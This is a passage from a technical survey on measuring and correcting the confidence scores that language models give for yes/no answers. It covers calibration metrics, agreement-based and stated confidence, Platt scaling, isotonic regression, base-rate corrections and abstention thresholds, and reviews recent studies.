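The first and third rows are both perfectly calibrated, but the third is much more useful. Someone who needs to be at least 90% sure before acting can act on half of the questions in the third row and on none in the first. An answerer could produce the first row by knowing only the overall share of true claims, so a low ECE doesn't show that a score can pick out the right answers. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026) warn in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* that real models can get a low ECE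 in this way when their scores cluster around a value close to their average accuracy.

AUROC, by contrast, does not measure calibration. It depends only on the order of the scores, so halving a set of calibrated scores ruins their calibration without changing the AUROC.

A score can do well on both ECE and AUROC without helping anyone choose between yes and no. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) simulated 100,000 questions of varying difficulty, with ten answers to each. One of their scores gave every answer to a question the same value, which was the chance that a typical answer to that question was right. It had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.83, because it separated easy questions from hard ones. On a yes/no question that a model gets right in 80% of runs, this score would give both yes and no 80%, though only one of them can be true.

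### Four scores that can serve as confidence

To measure a model's confidence in a yes/no answer, a tester could use the agreement rate, the token probability, the stated confidence or P(True). To get P(True), the tester shows the model its own answer, asks whether it is true, and reads the token probability of "True". *Not One Belief* (2026) reports that Kadavath and others (2022) found P(True) fairly well calibrated for large models on many tasks.

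Measuring P(True) for a yes/no question nearly repeats the question. "Did the bridge open before 1900?" becomes "Is it true that the answer is yes?", and a model that leans towards "yes" may also lean towards "True". As with opposite questions, the tester can check for this bias by also asking whether the answer is no and seeing if the two probabilities add up to 100%.

Some studies use the name P(True) for a slightly different procedure. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, a study from September 2026, was done without access to token probabilities. Instead, the model was shown its earlier answer in a second call and wrote a probability that the answer was true, so this P(True) is another form of stated confidence.

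### Which score separates right answers from wrong ones

*An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* compared stated confidence with agreement on 100 trivia questions, one of which was later dropped because its correct answer was disputed. Each model gave its stated confidence with its original answer. It also answered each question three more times, and the agreement score was the share of these answers that matched the original.

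| Score | AUROC, DeepSeek Flash | AUROC, Claude Sonnet 5 | Brier score, DeepSeek Flash | Brier score, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.956 | 0.937 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| P(True), as written by the model | 0.920 | 0.959 | 0.132 | 0.061 |
| Agreement with three more answers | 0.765 | 0.790 | 0.057 | 0.148 |

Stated confidence clearly beat three-sample agreement. The models were right 91% and 92% of the time, so a constant confidence equal to their accuracy would have had Brier scores of about 0.083 and 0.074. DeepSeek's P(True) ranked the answers well but scored worse than this constant. P(True) averaged 78%, far below the model's accuracy, so its low Brier rank is mostly due to poor calibration.

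DeepSeek made nine errors, and in four of them all three extra answers repeated the original mistake. These errors got the highest possible agreement score, so even if every correct answer had also got the highest score, the AUROC could not have exceeded

$$\frac{5}{9} + \frac{1}{2}\cdot\frac{4}{9} \approx 0.78.$$

The actual figure was 0.765, so nearly all of the shortfall comes from these four errors. More runs would help only if some of the four were not true self-consistent errors. But with nine errors from one model and eight from the other, a few different questions could have changed the results noticeably.

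Ding got a different order on 50 graduate-level science questions with gpt-4.1-mini. The rank correlation with correctness was 0.31 for agreement, 0.21 for the average of ten stated confidences and 0.19 for P(True). The 95% intervals (0.05 to 0.57 for agreement, and from −0.10 to nearly 0.5 for the other two) are too wide for this to be evidence for any particular order. All three scores were badly calibrated, with an ECE between 0.30 and 0.39. The script could read the stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, and for only 3 of 50 competition mathematics problems.

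Müller and colleagues disagree most sharply with the September study. They collected 685,000 responses from up to 20 open models on seven science and mathematics tests, and conclude that only agreement was well calibrated. Stated confidence was usually high whether or not the answer was right, although it was somewhat better calibrated in some reasoning models. P(True) was often close to 100%.

The two studies used very different models and questions. The September study used short trivia questions and two commercial models that rarely made mistakes. Müller and colleagues used open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, whose answers included long chains of reasoning. The studies also differed in how much they emphasized ranking and calibration. A score can rank answers well and still be poorly calibrated, as DeepSeek's P(True) shows.

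Agreement looked well calibrated in Müller and colleagues' study and badly calibrated in Ding's, though both used graduate-level science questions from GPQA. This difference is harder to explain, but the way they counted answers may account for part of it. Müller and colleagues turned each question into four yes/no questions by presenting each option separately and having the model judge ten times whether it was correct.

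Suppose a model judges each option in a four-option question with a yes or no, always accepts exactly one option, and gets half of the questions right. When it accepts the right option, all four of its judgements are correct. When it accepts a wrong one, two of the four are still correct, because it rejects the other two wrong options. It is therefore right on 75% of the judgements but only 50% of the questions. If its average agreement is 90% in both cases, it is overconfident by 15 points on the judgements and by 40 points on the questions.

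Müller and colleagues summarize each score by the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins. This measure is also more lenient than ECE, because a score that is 20 points too high in every bin would still have a perfect correlation. They also inspected the reliability diagrams, which would reveal such a gap.

Token probabilities are most useful when the model answers directly. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) reports that a score based on them ranked correct answers better than stated confidence did in every comparison with non-reasoning models. With reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. We would expect this if the reasoning usually determines the answer before the model writes the final token.

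Training also affects calibration. When Müller and colleagues asked for a single answer letter, many instruction-tuned models (ones trained to follow instructions) put nearly all the probability on one option. Among the reasoning models, gpt-oss and Magistral did the same, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept more of the probability on other options and were calibrated about as well as their base models, or better. The study can't show which part of the training caused this.

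### Stable scores and informative scores

A score is hard to use if it changes with the wording of the prompt. Xia and colleagues tested P(True), stated confidence, token probability and two trained scores on nine models, with several equivalent prompts for each. They left out agreement because it needs many answers to produce one score. P(True) had the highest average AUROC but was less stable than the trained scores, and stated confidence was the least stable. In one example with GPT-4o, P(True) ranged from 38% to 100% across prompts, and stated confidence from 5% to 95%.

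A stable confidence score is of little use if it stays the same when the answer changes. On a biology question whose correct answer was the ovary, GPT-4o stated 90% confidence in that answer and 95% in a wrong one, the fallopian tube. Its P(True) was 100% for the ovary and 0% for the fallopian tube. This is a single example, but on average only P(True) and token probability distinguished between different answers better than random numbers did.

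Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil (2026), in *Consistent but Miscalibrated*, separated consistency from accuracy by supplying the probabilities. They gave nine models lists of 100 risk estimates, such as 0.08, 0.06 and 0.12, and asked them to describe how likely the event was, on a seven-step scale from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and how certain the prediction was. The lists varied in their most probable value and in how widely the estimates were spread. They ran each prompt ten times at each of ten temperatures.

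GPT-5.4 chose the same words in all ten repetitions of every prompt, giving it a consistency score of 1.0. Its calibration score was 0.96 for likelihood but only 0.37 for certainty. The study uses "calibration" in a different sense, to mean whether stronger words go with higher numbers and whether the model uses the whole scale. GPT-5.4 used moderate phrases for certainty however widely the estimates were spread. The score of 0.37 depends partly on how the study measured certainty, and rose to 0.57 when Cerda-Mardini and colleagues used the variance of the distribution instead. A tester who saw the same phrase all ten times could still easily have mistaken the repetition for a precise judgement.

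### Confidence on hard and easy questions

*Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a preregistered study, compared the stated confidence of 11 models from 2024 and 2025 with their accuracy on six tests. On average, the models stated 88% confidence and were right 79% of the time.

One of the tests consists of true/false questions. These are the results for five of the models:

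| Model | Correct | Average stated confidence | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-o3 | 86% | 83% | 0.04 |
| GPT-4o | 85% | 93% | 0.08 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85% | 99% | 0.15 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 84% | 92% | 0.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 69% | 86% | 0.17 |

The first four models were about equally accurate, but their average confidence ranged from 83% to 99%. A stated confidence of 95% therefore means different things from different models.

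GPT-o3 looks well calibrated in this table, but this may be partly luck. Across four tests with fixed answer options, its average confidence stayed between 76% and 83%, while its accuracy ranged from 86% to 98%. On a reading comprehension test, for example, it was right 98% of the time with an average confidence of 76%. Its accuracy happened to be closest to its usual confidence on the true/false questions.

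Some of the apparent overconfidence on such tests may come from faulty answer keys, because a correct answer that the key marks as wrong looks like an overconfident mistake. In the September study, automatic marking gave the two models accuracies of 86% and 88%. A manual check of every supposed error raised these to 91% and 92%.

Michael and colleagues also built LifeEval, a test whose difficulty they could control. In a typical question, an American man has lived to at least 25, and the model must predict the age at which he will die and give its confidence that this is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official life tables give the actual probability that the prediction falls within that range, so each stated confidence can be compared with a known probability.

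For the one-year range, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, but the actual probability was 9.6%. For the 20-year range, their confidence was 80.5% and the actual probability was 92.0%. The models were overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on the easiest. Their confidence rose as the questions got easier, but only by 46 percentage points, while the actual probability rose by 82.

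People show this pattern too, and psychologists call it the hard-easy effect. If stated confidence is a noisy signal that changes less than accuracy does, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones, even without a special bias towards confidence.

The hard-easy effect was much weaker in the five reasoning models, which had an average ECE of 0.04 on LifeEval, compared with 0.15 for the other six models. Some of the reasoning models may have memorized the life tables. Another model used as a judge found strong signs of memorization in about half of GPT-o3's answers and 71% of those from DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The hard-easy effect remained after these answers were removed.

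*Beyond Confidence* (2026) found a similar difference with 12 models. On its standard tasks, the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy ranged from −3 to 41 percentage points, depending on the model. On its hard tasks, every model was overconfident, by 20 to 63 points.

### Figures for more recent models

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), by ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, is the broadest comparison of recent commercial models. It covers 15 models, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which are no longer their companies' newest. Each model answered 200 unpublished four-option questions three times and stated its confidence. The questions covered spatial reasoning, exact calculation, the wording of famous texts, and facts that only someone who was there could know, such as the colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

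Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier scores, both 0.103. GPT-5 scored 0.117 at its standard reasoning setting and 0.141 at its low setting. Guessing at random with a stated confidence of 25% would score 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of Google's newer models, had the worst score, 0.367. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question scored 0.105.

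ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score as a measure of calibration, but it also rewards accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro was right 82.7% of the time, so a constant confidence of 82.7% would have scored $0.827 \cdot 0.173 \approx 0.143$ without separating any right answers from wrong ones. Its actual score of 0.103 shows that its stated confidence did separate them to some extent.

On the questions about unknowable facts, the stronger models typically stated 25% confidence, the chance of guessing correctly among four options. They were right far more often than that, perhaps because some options were more plausible than others. Claude Opus 4.6 was underconfident on all four kinds of questions, so a user who took its percentages literally would have trusted its answers too little.

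## Methods for calibrating yes/no answers

A tester can often correct a miscalibrated score without changing the model. Most methods need a labelled set, which is a set of questions with known answers. The tester asks the model these questions, measures how often yes is correct when the model gives a particular score, and applies that frequency to new questions with the same score.

### A single yes or no

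Suppose the labelled set contains 100 true claims and 100 false ones, and the model judges each claim once. It says yes to 90 of the true claims and 30 of the false ones. Its sensitivity, the share of true claims it accepts, is 90%. Its specificity, the share of false claims it rejects, is 70%. If a fraction $\pi$ of the new claims is true, Bayes' rule gives the chance that a yes is correct:

$$P(\text{true} \mid \text{yes}) = \frac{0.9\,\pi}{0.9\,\pi + 0.3\,(1-\pi)}$$

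If a model says yes to 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones, its yes answers are correct 75% of the time when half of the claims are true, and 25% of the time when a tenth are. In the second case, 1,000 claims include 100 true ones, and the model says yes to 90 of those and to 270 of the 900 false ones.

The calculation is easier with odds. A yes answer triples the odds that a claim is true, because the model answers yes to true claims three times as often as to false ones. For example, odds of 1 to 1 become 3 to 1, and odds of 1 to 9 become 3 to 9. A no answer divides the odds by seven.

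The base rate matters for more accurate models too. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of items from different reviews were similar. It recognized 61 of 70 similar pairs and wrongly called 3 of the 94 other pairs similar, so a yes multiplies the odds that a pair is similar by about 27. A yes is then 96% likely to be correct if half of all pairs are similar, but only 22% likely if one in a hundred is.

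If the tester doesn't know the base rate of the new claims, the share of yeses can help to estimate it. In the first example, we expect the model to say yes to a fraction $0.3 + 0.6\pi$ of the claims, so if it says yes to 36%, about 10% are true. The general formula, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978, is

$$\hat{\pi} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1},$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the share of yeses, $q_1$ the sensitivity and $q_0$ the specificity. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to models that grade other models' answers. One of their examples has the same error rates as ours. The raw share of yeses is then too high when fewer than 75% of the answers are correct, and too low when more than 75% are.

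With 100 true and 100 false claims in the labelled set, the 10% estimate has a 95% margin of error of about 13.5 percentage points, even if there are so many new claims that the share of yeses is exact. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample, then labelling more of whichever kind of claim contributes most to the uncertainty. Here that is false claims, and using 180 false claims and 20 true ones reduces the margin to about 10 points. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the estimate becomes unstable if the model says yes to false claims almost as often as to true ones, because the denominator is then close to zero.

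### Correcting a score for a new base rate

The same correction works for a calibrated probability $p$. If the base rate changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the new probability $p'$ satisfies

$$\ln\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + \ln\frac{\pi'}{1-\pi'} - \ln\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}.$$

For example, if half the claims in the labelled set are true, a score of 90% becomes 50% for a new set in which only a tenth are true.

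*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* (Alexandari, Kundaje and Shrikumar, 2019) describes an older algorithm for cases where the new base rate is unknown. Starting with the old base rate, it averages the scores for the new claims, takes this average as the new base rate, and corrects the scores for it. It repeats these steps until the average stops changing. In our example, a yes starts at 75% and a no at 12.5%. With 36% yeses, the first average is 35%, the second is 27%, and the process ends at 10%, the same answer as before.

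The algorithm assumes that the scores were calibrated at the old base rate. In tests on image classification, Alexandari and colleagues got the best results by calibrating the scores first, with a method that can correct a systematic preference for some answers. Both ways of estimating the base rate also assume that the model responds to true claims, and to false claims, as it did before. This assumption fails if, for instance, the old false claims were obvious nonsense and the new ones are popular misconceptions.

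### Turning 18 yeses into a probability

When the tester repeats each question, a count replaces the single answer. A count of 20 yeses in 20 runs would give a share of 100%, whose log-odds are infinite, so the tester first smooths the share:

$$s = \frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

Here $k$ is the number of yeses and $n$ is the number of runs. The value $s$ is the probability of a yes we would expect after seeing the runs if all values from 0 to 1 were equally plausible beforehand. For 18 yeses in 20 runs, $s$ is 19/22, or about 86%. For 20 yeses, it is about 95%.

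The 86% still estimates how often the model says yes. To convert it to a probability that yes is true, the tester can use Platt scaling, which fits a straight line to the log-odds:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = A \ln\frac{s}{1-s} + B$$

Suppose the slope $A$ is 0.4 and the intercept $B$ is −0.1. The log-odds of 86% are 1.85, and $0.4 \cdot 1.85 - 0.1 = 0.64$, which corresponds to a probability of 65%. The tester would report a 65% chance that yes is correct, although the model said yes in 90% of the runs.

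The two numbers come from the labelled set. Suppose it has 100 claims with 18 yeses each, of which 65 are true, and 100 claims with 2 yeses each, of which 30 are true. The log-odds of the smoothed shares are 1.85 and −1.85, and the log-odds of 65% and 30% are 0.62 and −0.85. The line through these two points has

$$A = \frac{0.62 - (-0.85)}{1.85 - (-1.85)} \approx 0.4, \qquad B = \frac{0.62 + (-0.85)}{2} \approx -0.1.$$

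A real labelled set contains many different counts, and no line will pass through all the points. The tester therefore uses a standard logistic regression program to find the slope and intercept with the lowest average log score on the labelled claims.

A slope below 1 means the shares of yeses are too extreme. The negative intercept means the model says yes slightly too often, since 10 yeses out of 20 would give a corrected probability of only 48%. A slope of 0.4 could come from a model that has calibrated credences but picks the likelier answer more often than matching would require, or from one that matches but is overconfident. Platt scaling gives the same corrected probability in both cases, so it can't distinguish them.

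Platt scaling fits only two numbers, so it can work with a few hundred labels. In the example, the 95% margin of error on the 65% is about 9 percentage points. The method's main weakness is that it can only fit a straight line. If claims with 20 yeses are much less reliable than the line predicts, perhaps because many of them are misconceptions, more labels won't correct the error.

### Other ways to fit the correction

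Temperature scaling is Platt scaling without the intercept. The tester divides the log-odds by a single number $T$, so a slope of 0.4 corresponds to a $T$ of 2.5. The tester fits this $T$ to the labelled set, and it is unrelated to the temperature at which the model produced its answers. Fitting one number takes the fewest labels, but it can't correct a preference for yes. In an earlier example, the majority answer was right for 82% of the claims with 18 yeses and 98% of the claims with 18 noes. Platt scaling would correct the confidence in both groups, but temperature scaling would leave it at about 90% in each, because that matches the average accuracy across the two.

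Beta calibration goes the other way and adds a third number:

$$\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = a \ln s - b \ln(1-s) + c$$

If $a$ and $b$ are equal, this is Platt scaling. If they differ, the correction can be stronger at one end of the scale than at the other. With $a = 0.8$, $b = 0.3$ and $c = 0$, 18 yeses give 62%, much less than the smoothed 86%, while 2 yeses give 18%, close to the smoothed 14%. The tester can fit all three numbers by logistic regression with $\ln s$ and $-\ln(1-s)$ as inputs. The most common problem is having few labelled claims at one end of the scale, which leaves $a$ or $b$ poorly determined. One of them can come out negative, and then more yeses can lower the probability.

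In histogram binning, the tester divides the scores into bins and replaces each score with the share of true claims in its bin. If 52 of 80 labelled claims with 17 to 20 yeses are true, every new claim in that range gets a probability of 65%. The method makes no assumption about the shape of the curve, but it needs a much larger labelled set. With 1,000 labels spread evenly over ten bins, the margin of error in a bin can still be 10 percentage points. The probability also jumps at bin boundaries, so one more yes can change it a great deal or not at all.

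Isotonic regression lets the data choose the bins, on the condition that a higher score never gets a lower probability. Suppose the tester has 20 labelled claims at each of four counts:

| Yeses out of 20 | True claims | Share true | After isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 8 of 20 | 40% | 40% |
| 14 | 13 of 20 | 65% | 60% |
| 16 | 11 of 20 | 55% | 60% |
| 18 | 16 of 20 | 80% | 80% |

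The shares for 14 and 16 yeses are in the wrong order, so the algorithm pools the two groups and gives both the combined share, 24 out of 40. It keeps merging neighbouring groups that are out of order, including pooled ones, until the share never falls as the number of yeses rises. With few labels, isotonic regression tends to follow chance patterns, especially at the lowest and highest scores. If the five labelled claims with the highest scores all happen to be true, new claims with such scores get a probability of 100%, and a single false claim among them makes the log score infinite.

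### Why no such correction can sort unanimous answers

All of these methods turn one score into one probability, so claims with the same count always get the same probability. If a model says yes all 20 times to each of 200 claims, and 140 of the claims are true, a good correction assigns 70% to each. The scores are then calibrated for this group, but the tester still doesn't know which 60 claims are false.

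More runs may help if the model gives its answer with 90% probability on some of the claims and 99.9% on others, but they can't help with self-consistent errors. For those, the tester needs a second measurement that varies within the group, such as another model's answer. Suppose a second model agrees on 150 of the 200 claims, of which 120 are true, and disagrees on the other 50, of which 20 are true. The tester can then assign a probability of 80% to each of the 150 claims and 40% to each of the 50. Logistic regression can assign probabilities using any number of inputs, including stated confidence or the question's topic, although each additional input requires more labels.

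### Removing a preference for yes without labels

Some methods try to remove a model's preference for one answer before any fitting, using token probabilities and no labels. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) introduced contextual calibration, in which the tester replaces the question's content with something meaningless, such as "N/A". A model without a preference should then give both answers equal probability. In one of the paper's examples, a sentiment question, GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%. The correction rescales the probabilities so that the meaningless input gets an even split.

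For a yes/no question, this means subtracting the log-odds of yes for a meaningless input from the log-odds of yes for the real question. If the model gives "N/A" a 61.8% chance of yes, the log-odds to subtract are 0.48, which lowers a real question's chance of yes from 70% to 59%. The paper averages over three meaningless inputs and notes that its aim is not to match confidence to accuracy. A model could lose its preference for yes and still be badly overconfident in both its yes and no answers.

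A meaningless input can itself bias the model towards one answer. *Batch Calibration* (2023) describes a task in which the model judges whether a sentence answers a question. When "N/A" replaces both the sentence and the question, the two texts are identical, and the model leans towards saying that they match. *Mitigating Label Biases for In-context Learning* (2023) replaces "N/A" with random words from the tester's own questions and averages over many such texts.

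*Batch Calibration* estimates a model's bias from its average prediction over a batch of real questions rather than from artificial inputs. This works best when true and false claims are about equally common. If 80% of the claims in the batch are true and the model gives yes an average probability of 80%, the method would treat that average as bias and lower a correct 80% to 50%.

These methods are still useful as a check. *TriCalRAG* (2026) applies two of them to test whether a known answer preference can explain why models give one of two labels far too often. But they need token probabilities, which many current hosted models don't provide, and a reasoning model given "N/A" may point out that the question is missing. A tester who has labels can correct a constant preference for yes with the intercept in Platt scaling. Without labels, averaging over option orders and opposite questions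 is the more practical correction.

### Agreement as a substitute for labels

Lyu, Shridhar and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency*, tested whether agreement could serve as confidence without any fitting. They sampled 40 answers per question from 11 models, including GPT-4 and several open models, on nine reasoning datasets. They compared the agreement rate with the gap between the shares of the two most common answers and with one minus the normalized entropy.

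All three methods usually had better Brier scores than stated confidence or token probabilities. For GPT-4, the three methods scored between 0.114 and 0.119, compared with 0.154 for confidence stated in words and 0.181 for confidence stated as a percentage. Most of the improvement came from the first few answers, and the scores stopped improving after about 15 to 20 answers.

The choice between the three measures matters less on a yes/no question, because all three rise and fall together and so rank questions identically. For 18 yeses and 2 noes, agreement is 0.90, the gap is 0.80 and the entropy measure is 0.53. Lyu and colleagues recommend the gap or the entropy measure for models trained on human preferences, and agreement for most others, perhaps partly because the gap and the entropy measure give lower numbers, which suits overconfident models. A tester who fits a correction to labelled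 data gets much the same result from any of the three.

Taking 20 or 40 answers to every new question is expensive. Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, found a way to predict agreement from a single answer, after a preparation stage that needs only two answers per question and no labels:

1. For each of a few hundred unlabelled questions, the tester takes one answer from the model and computes a score for it, such as the average token probability.
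2. The tester takes a second, independent answer to the same question and records a 1 if the two agree and a 0 if they don't.
3. Isotonic regression on these pairs shows how often answers with a certain score agree with a second answer.
4. For a new question, the tester takes one answer, computes its score, and reads off the expected agreement as the confidence.

A single 0 or 1 is a very noisy estimate of one question's agreement rate, but it is correct on average. If 100 answers have scores near 0.8 and 72 of them match a second answer to the same question, then about 72% of further answers to these questions would match too. The tester doesn't need to know the agreement rate of any individual question.

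In a longer version, the tester first uses the model's internal activations to train a small predictor of agreement, then uses the predictor's output as the score. The tester must fit the regression on questions that weren't used to train the predictor.

Zollo and colleagues tried both versions on mathematics and factual questions, with nine open models and up to five datasets each. These are averages over 36 combinations of model and dataset:

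| Source of the confidence score | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, uncorrected | 0.197 | 0.655 |
| Stated confidence | 0.268 | 0.635 |
| Token probabilities, corrected by agreement | 0.069 | 0.647 |
| Trained predictor, corrected by agreement | 0.083 | 0.685 |
| Agreement with 100 further answers | 0.090 | 0.836 |
| Trained predictor, with correctness labels | 0.051 | 0.732 |

The correction greatly reduced the calibration error of token probabilities but did not improve how well they ranked answers, as expected, because it never reverses the order of two scores. Actual agreement with 100 answers ranked answers much better than any prediction from one answer. Zollo and colleagues also tried Platt scaling, temperature scaling and histogram binning in place of isotonic regression. With the trained predictor, isotonic regression did about as well as the two scaling methods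 and better than binning. With token probabilities, it did better than all three.

This method predicts agreement rather than whether an answer is true. Zollo and colleagues prove that the predicted agreement approaches the actual agreement as the number of questions grows, whatever the score. Their bound on the error is a constant times $n^{-1/6}\sqrt{\ln n}$. For 400 questions, that expression is about 0.9 before multiplying by the constant, so the bound guarantees very little. Even a perfect prediction of agreement is only as good a guide to the truth as agreement itself. If a model repeats a misconception in every run, the method will correctly predict 100% agreement and report 100% confidence in a false answer.

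Yes/no questions make this problem worse, because a maximizer gives the same answer every time even when its confidence is low. None of the five datasets consists of yes/no questions, so the low calibration errors in the table may not carry over to such questions. A tester with even 100 or 200 correctness labels should at least check the result against them.

### Training a model to state calibrated confidence

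Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities in the first place. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, have the model give an answer and a confidence $q$, and use the reward

$$R = z - (q - z)^2,$$

where $z$ is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. The second term is the Brier score. If the answer is correct with probability $p$, the expected reward is

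$$p - p(1-q)^2 - (1-p)q^2 = p^2 - (q-p)^2.$$

For any given answer, the average reward is highest when the stated confidence $q$ equals $p$, the probability that the answer is correct. This maximum is $p^2$, so the model also does best by giving the answer most likely to be correct. If yes has a 70% chance of being correct, answering yes with 70% confidence earns 0.49 on average, yes with 100% confidence earns 0.40, and no with 30% confidence earns 0.09.

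The log score is also proper, but it would not work here. If the model has an even chance of being right and states 50% confidence, its expected reward is $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$. It could get 0 instead by giving an answer that is certain to be wrong, such as a word that is neither yes nor no, and stating 0% confidence. The Brier score avoids this problem because its penalty never exceeds 1.

Damani and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on questions that require several passages of text, after removing some of the passages. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets.

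| Model | Correct, training task | ECE, training task | Correct, other tasks | ECE, other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward for correctness and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the questions and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. Training with the combined reward removed most of this overconfidence with little loss of accuracy. On unfamiliar tasks, however, the model's confidence still differed from its accuracy by an average of 21 percentage points, and it sometimes gave high confidence to contradictory answers in different runs.

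Others have had trouble reproducing the improvement. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports several attempts with a similar reward on a 14-billion-parameter model. In the longest, average stated confidence stayed between 91% and 93% while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. These runs were only lightly tuned. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) offers a possible reason: in overconfident models, the changes that raise accuracy partly work against those that improve calibration. Its method therefore trains accuracy and calibration separately.

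Another variant compares the stated confidence with the share of correct answers in a group of answers to the same question. *Confidence-Calibrated Small-Large Language Model Collaboration for Cost-Efficient Reasoning* (2026) uses the same target for every answer in the group. This is risky for yes/no questions because "yes" and "no" would get the same confidence, as with the question-level score that Xia and colleagues simulated.

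Reinforcement learning may be unnecessary for a model that only has to output a probability of yes. When developers know the correct answers, they can train the model directly on a proper score. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) points out that direct training has the same optimum and avoids the random variation from sampling answers.

### When to abstain

Many users want an answer only when the model is likely enough to be right, and don't need a probability for every claim. If a mistake loses nine points and a correct answer gains one, as in the scoring scheme of Kalai and colleagues, answering has a positive expected score only when the chance of being right is above 90%. If the probabilities are calibrated, a tester can apply this threshold to them directly.

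He, He and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets*, trained models to follow such a threshold directly from the prompt. They attribute the failure of an earlier attempt to a common training algorithm that subtracts the average reward in a group of answers and then divides by the standard deviation. If half of the answers in a group are wrong and half are abstentions, the rewards are −1 and 0 at a target of 50%, and −9 and 0 at a target of 90%. The algorithm converts both pairs to −1 and +1, which removes the larger penalty for wrong answers at the higher target.

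Their method leaves out the division and gradually scales down the rewards for high targets, which would otherwise dominate training. When they raised the target from 10% to 90%, their smaller model's abstention rate rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%, still well short of the 90% target.

A tester who wants a guarantee on the error rate can set the agreement threshold using a labelled set. Suppose the rule is to accept only unanimous answers, and at most 10% of them should be wrong. If 12 of 200 unanimous answers in the labelled set are wrong, the observed error rate is 6% and the one-sided 95% upper limit is about 9.6%, so the rule passes. With 13 errors, the limit would be slightly above 10% and the rule would fail. With no errors, 29 unanimous answers are enough for a 10% limit, but a 1% limit requires 299.

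The tester may want to relax the rule to accept 19 yeses out of 20, then 18. Trying many thresholds and keeping the best would invalidate the 95% confidence level, because one of them might pass by luck. A simple solution is to test the thresholds in an order fixed in advance, from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. The chance of choosing a threshold whose true error rate is above the limit is then at most 5%, if the new questions come from the same population as the labelled ones.

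For some models, no threshold will pass. Nearly half of gpt-4.1's high-agreement answers in Ding's science data were wrong, so a rule based on agreement would probably have to reject every answer. The guarantee covers only the average error rate over accepted answers, so the rate on a particular topic may be much higher.

Conformal prediction, a popular family of methods with guarantees, controls a different error rate. It returns a set of answers that contains the correct one with a chosen probability, such as 90%. For a yes/no question, the set can be "yes", "no" or both, and returning both amounts to abstaining. Suppose the method returns both answers to 60 of 100 questions and a single answer to the other 40. The 60 sets with both answers always contain the correct one, so all ten permitted errors can fall on the 40 single answers, leaving only 75% of them correct. *Selecting Informative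 Conformal Prediction Sets with an Optimized FCR-Controlled Approach* (2026) develops a procedure that controls the error rate among the sets it selects.

### When new questions differ from the labelled set

Every correction described here can fail when the tester applies it to different questions. A change in the base rate alone is easiest to handle, because the model's behaviour on true claims and on false claims stays the same. If the questions also become harder or cover other topics, the sensitivity and specificity can change too, and the tester can't detect this from the share of yeses alone. In the study of AI reviewers, none of the labelled pairs had two human reviewers. The correction for pairs with two human reviewers therefore assumes that GPT-5.4 makes the same mistakes on them as on the labelled pairs, which the study calls plausible but untested.

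Zollo and colleagues fitted calibration methods on one dataset and tested them on another. When they moved between factual datasets, their trained predictor had an ECE of 0.157, compared with 0.290 for uncorrected token probabilities. But when they moved between two mathematics datasets, correcting the token probabilities made calibration worse, raising ECE from 0.101 to 0.140.

The settings also have to stay the same. A model that answers with a single token might say yes 86% of the time at a temperature of 1, which the correction fitted earlier turns into 65%. At a temperature of 0.5, the log-odds double and the model says yes about 98% of the time. The same correction would then give 80% for the same claim, although only the temperature has changed. A new prompt, a different amount of reasoning or an updated model can cause similar errors.

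The best check is to label a random sample of the new questions. If the old correction gives about a 65% probability of yes for 100 of them and yes is correct for only 45, the gap is too large to be chance, and the tester should fit the correction again. With a small sample, it may be safer to keep the old slope and adjust only the intercept, because fitting one number takes fewer labels than fitting two, but this won't be enough if the slope has changed. *Selecting Informative Conformal Prediction Sets* suggests splitting the labelled sample when guarantees are needed, using one part to improve the scores and the other to apply the procedure.

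## How belief, credence and conviction differ

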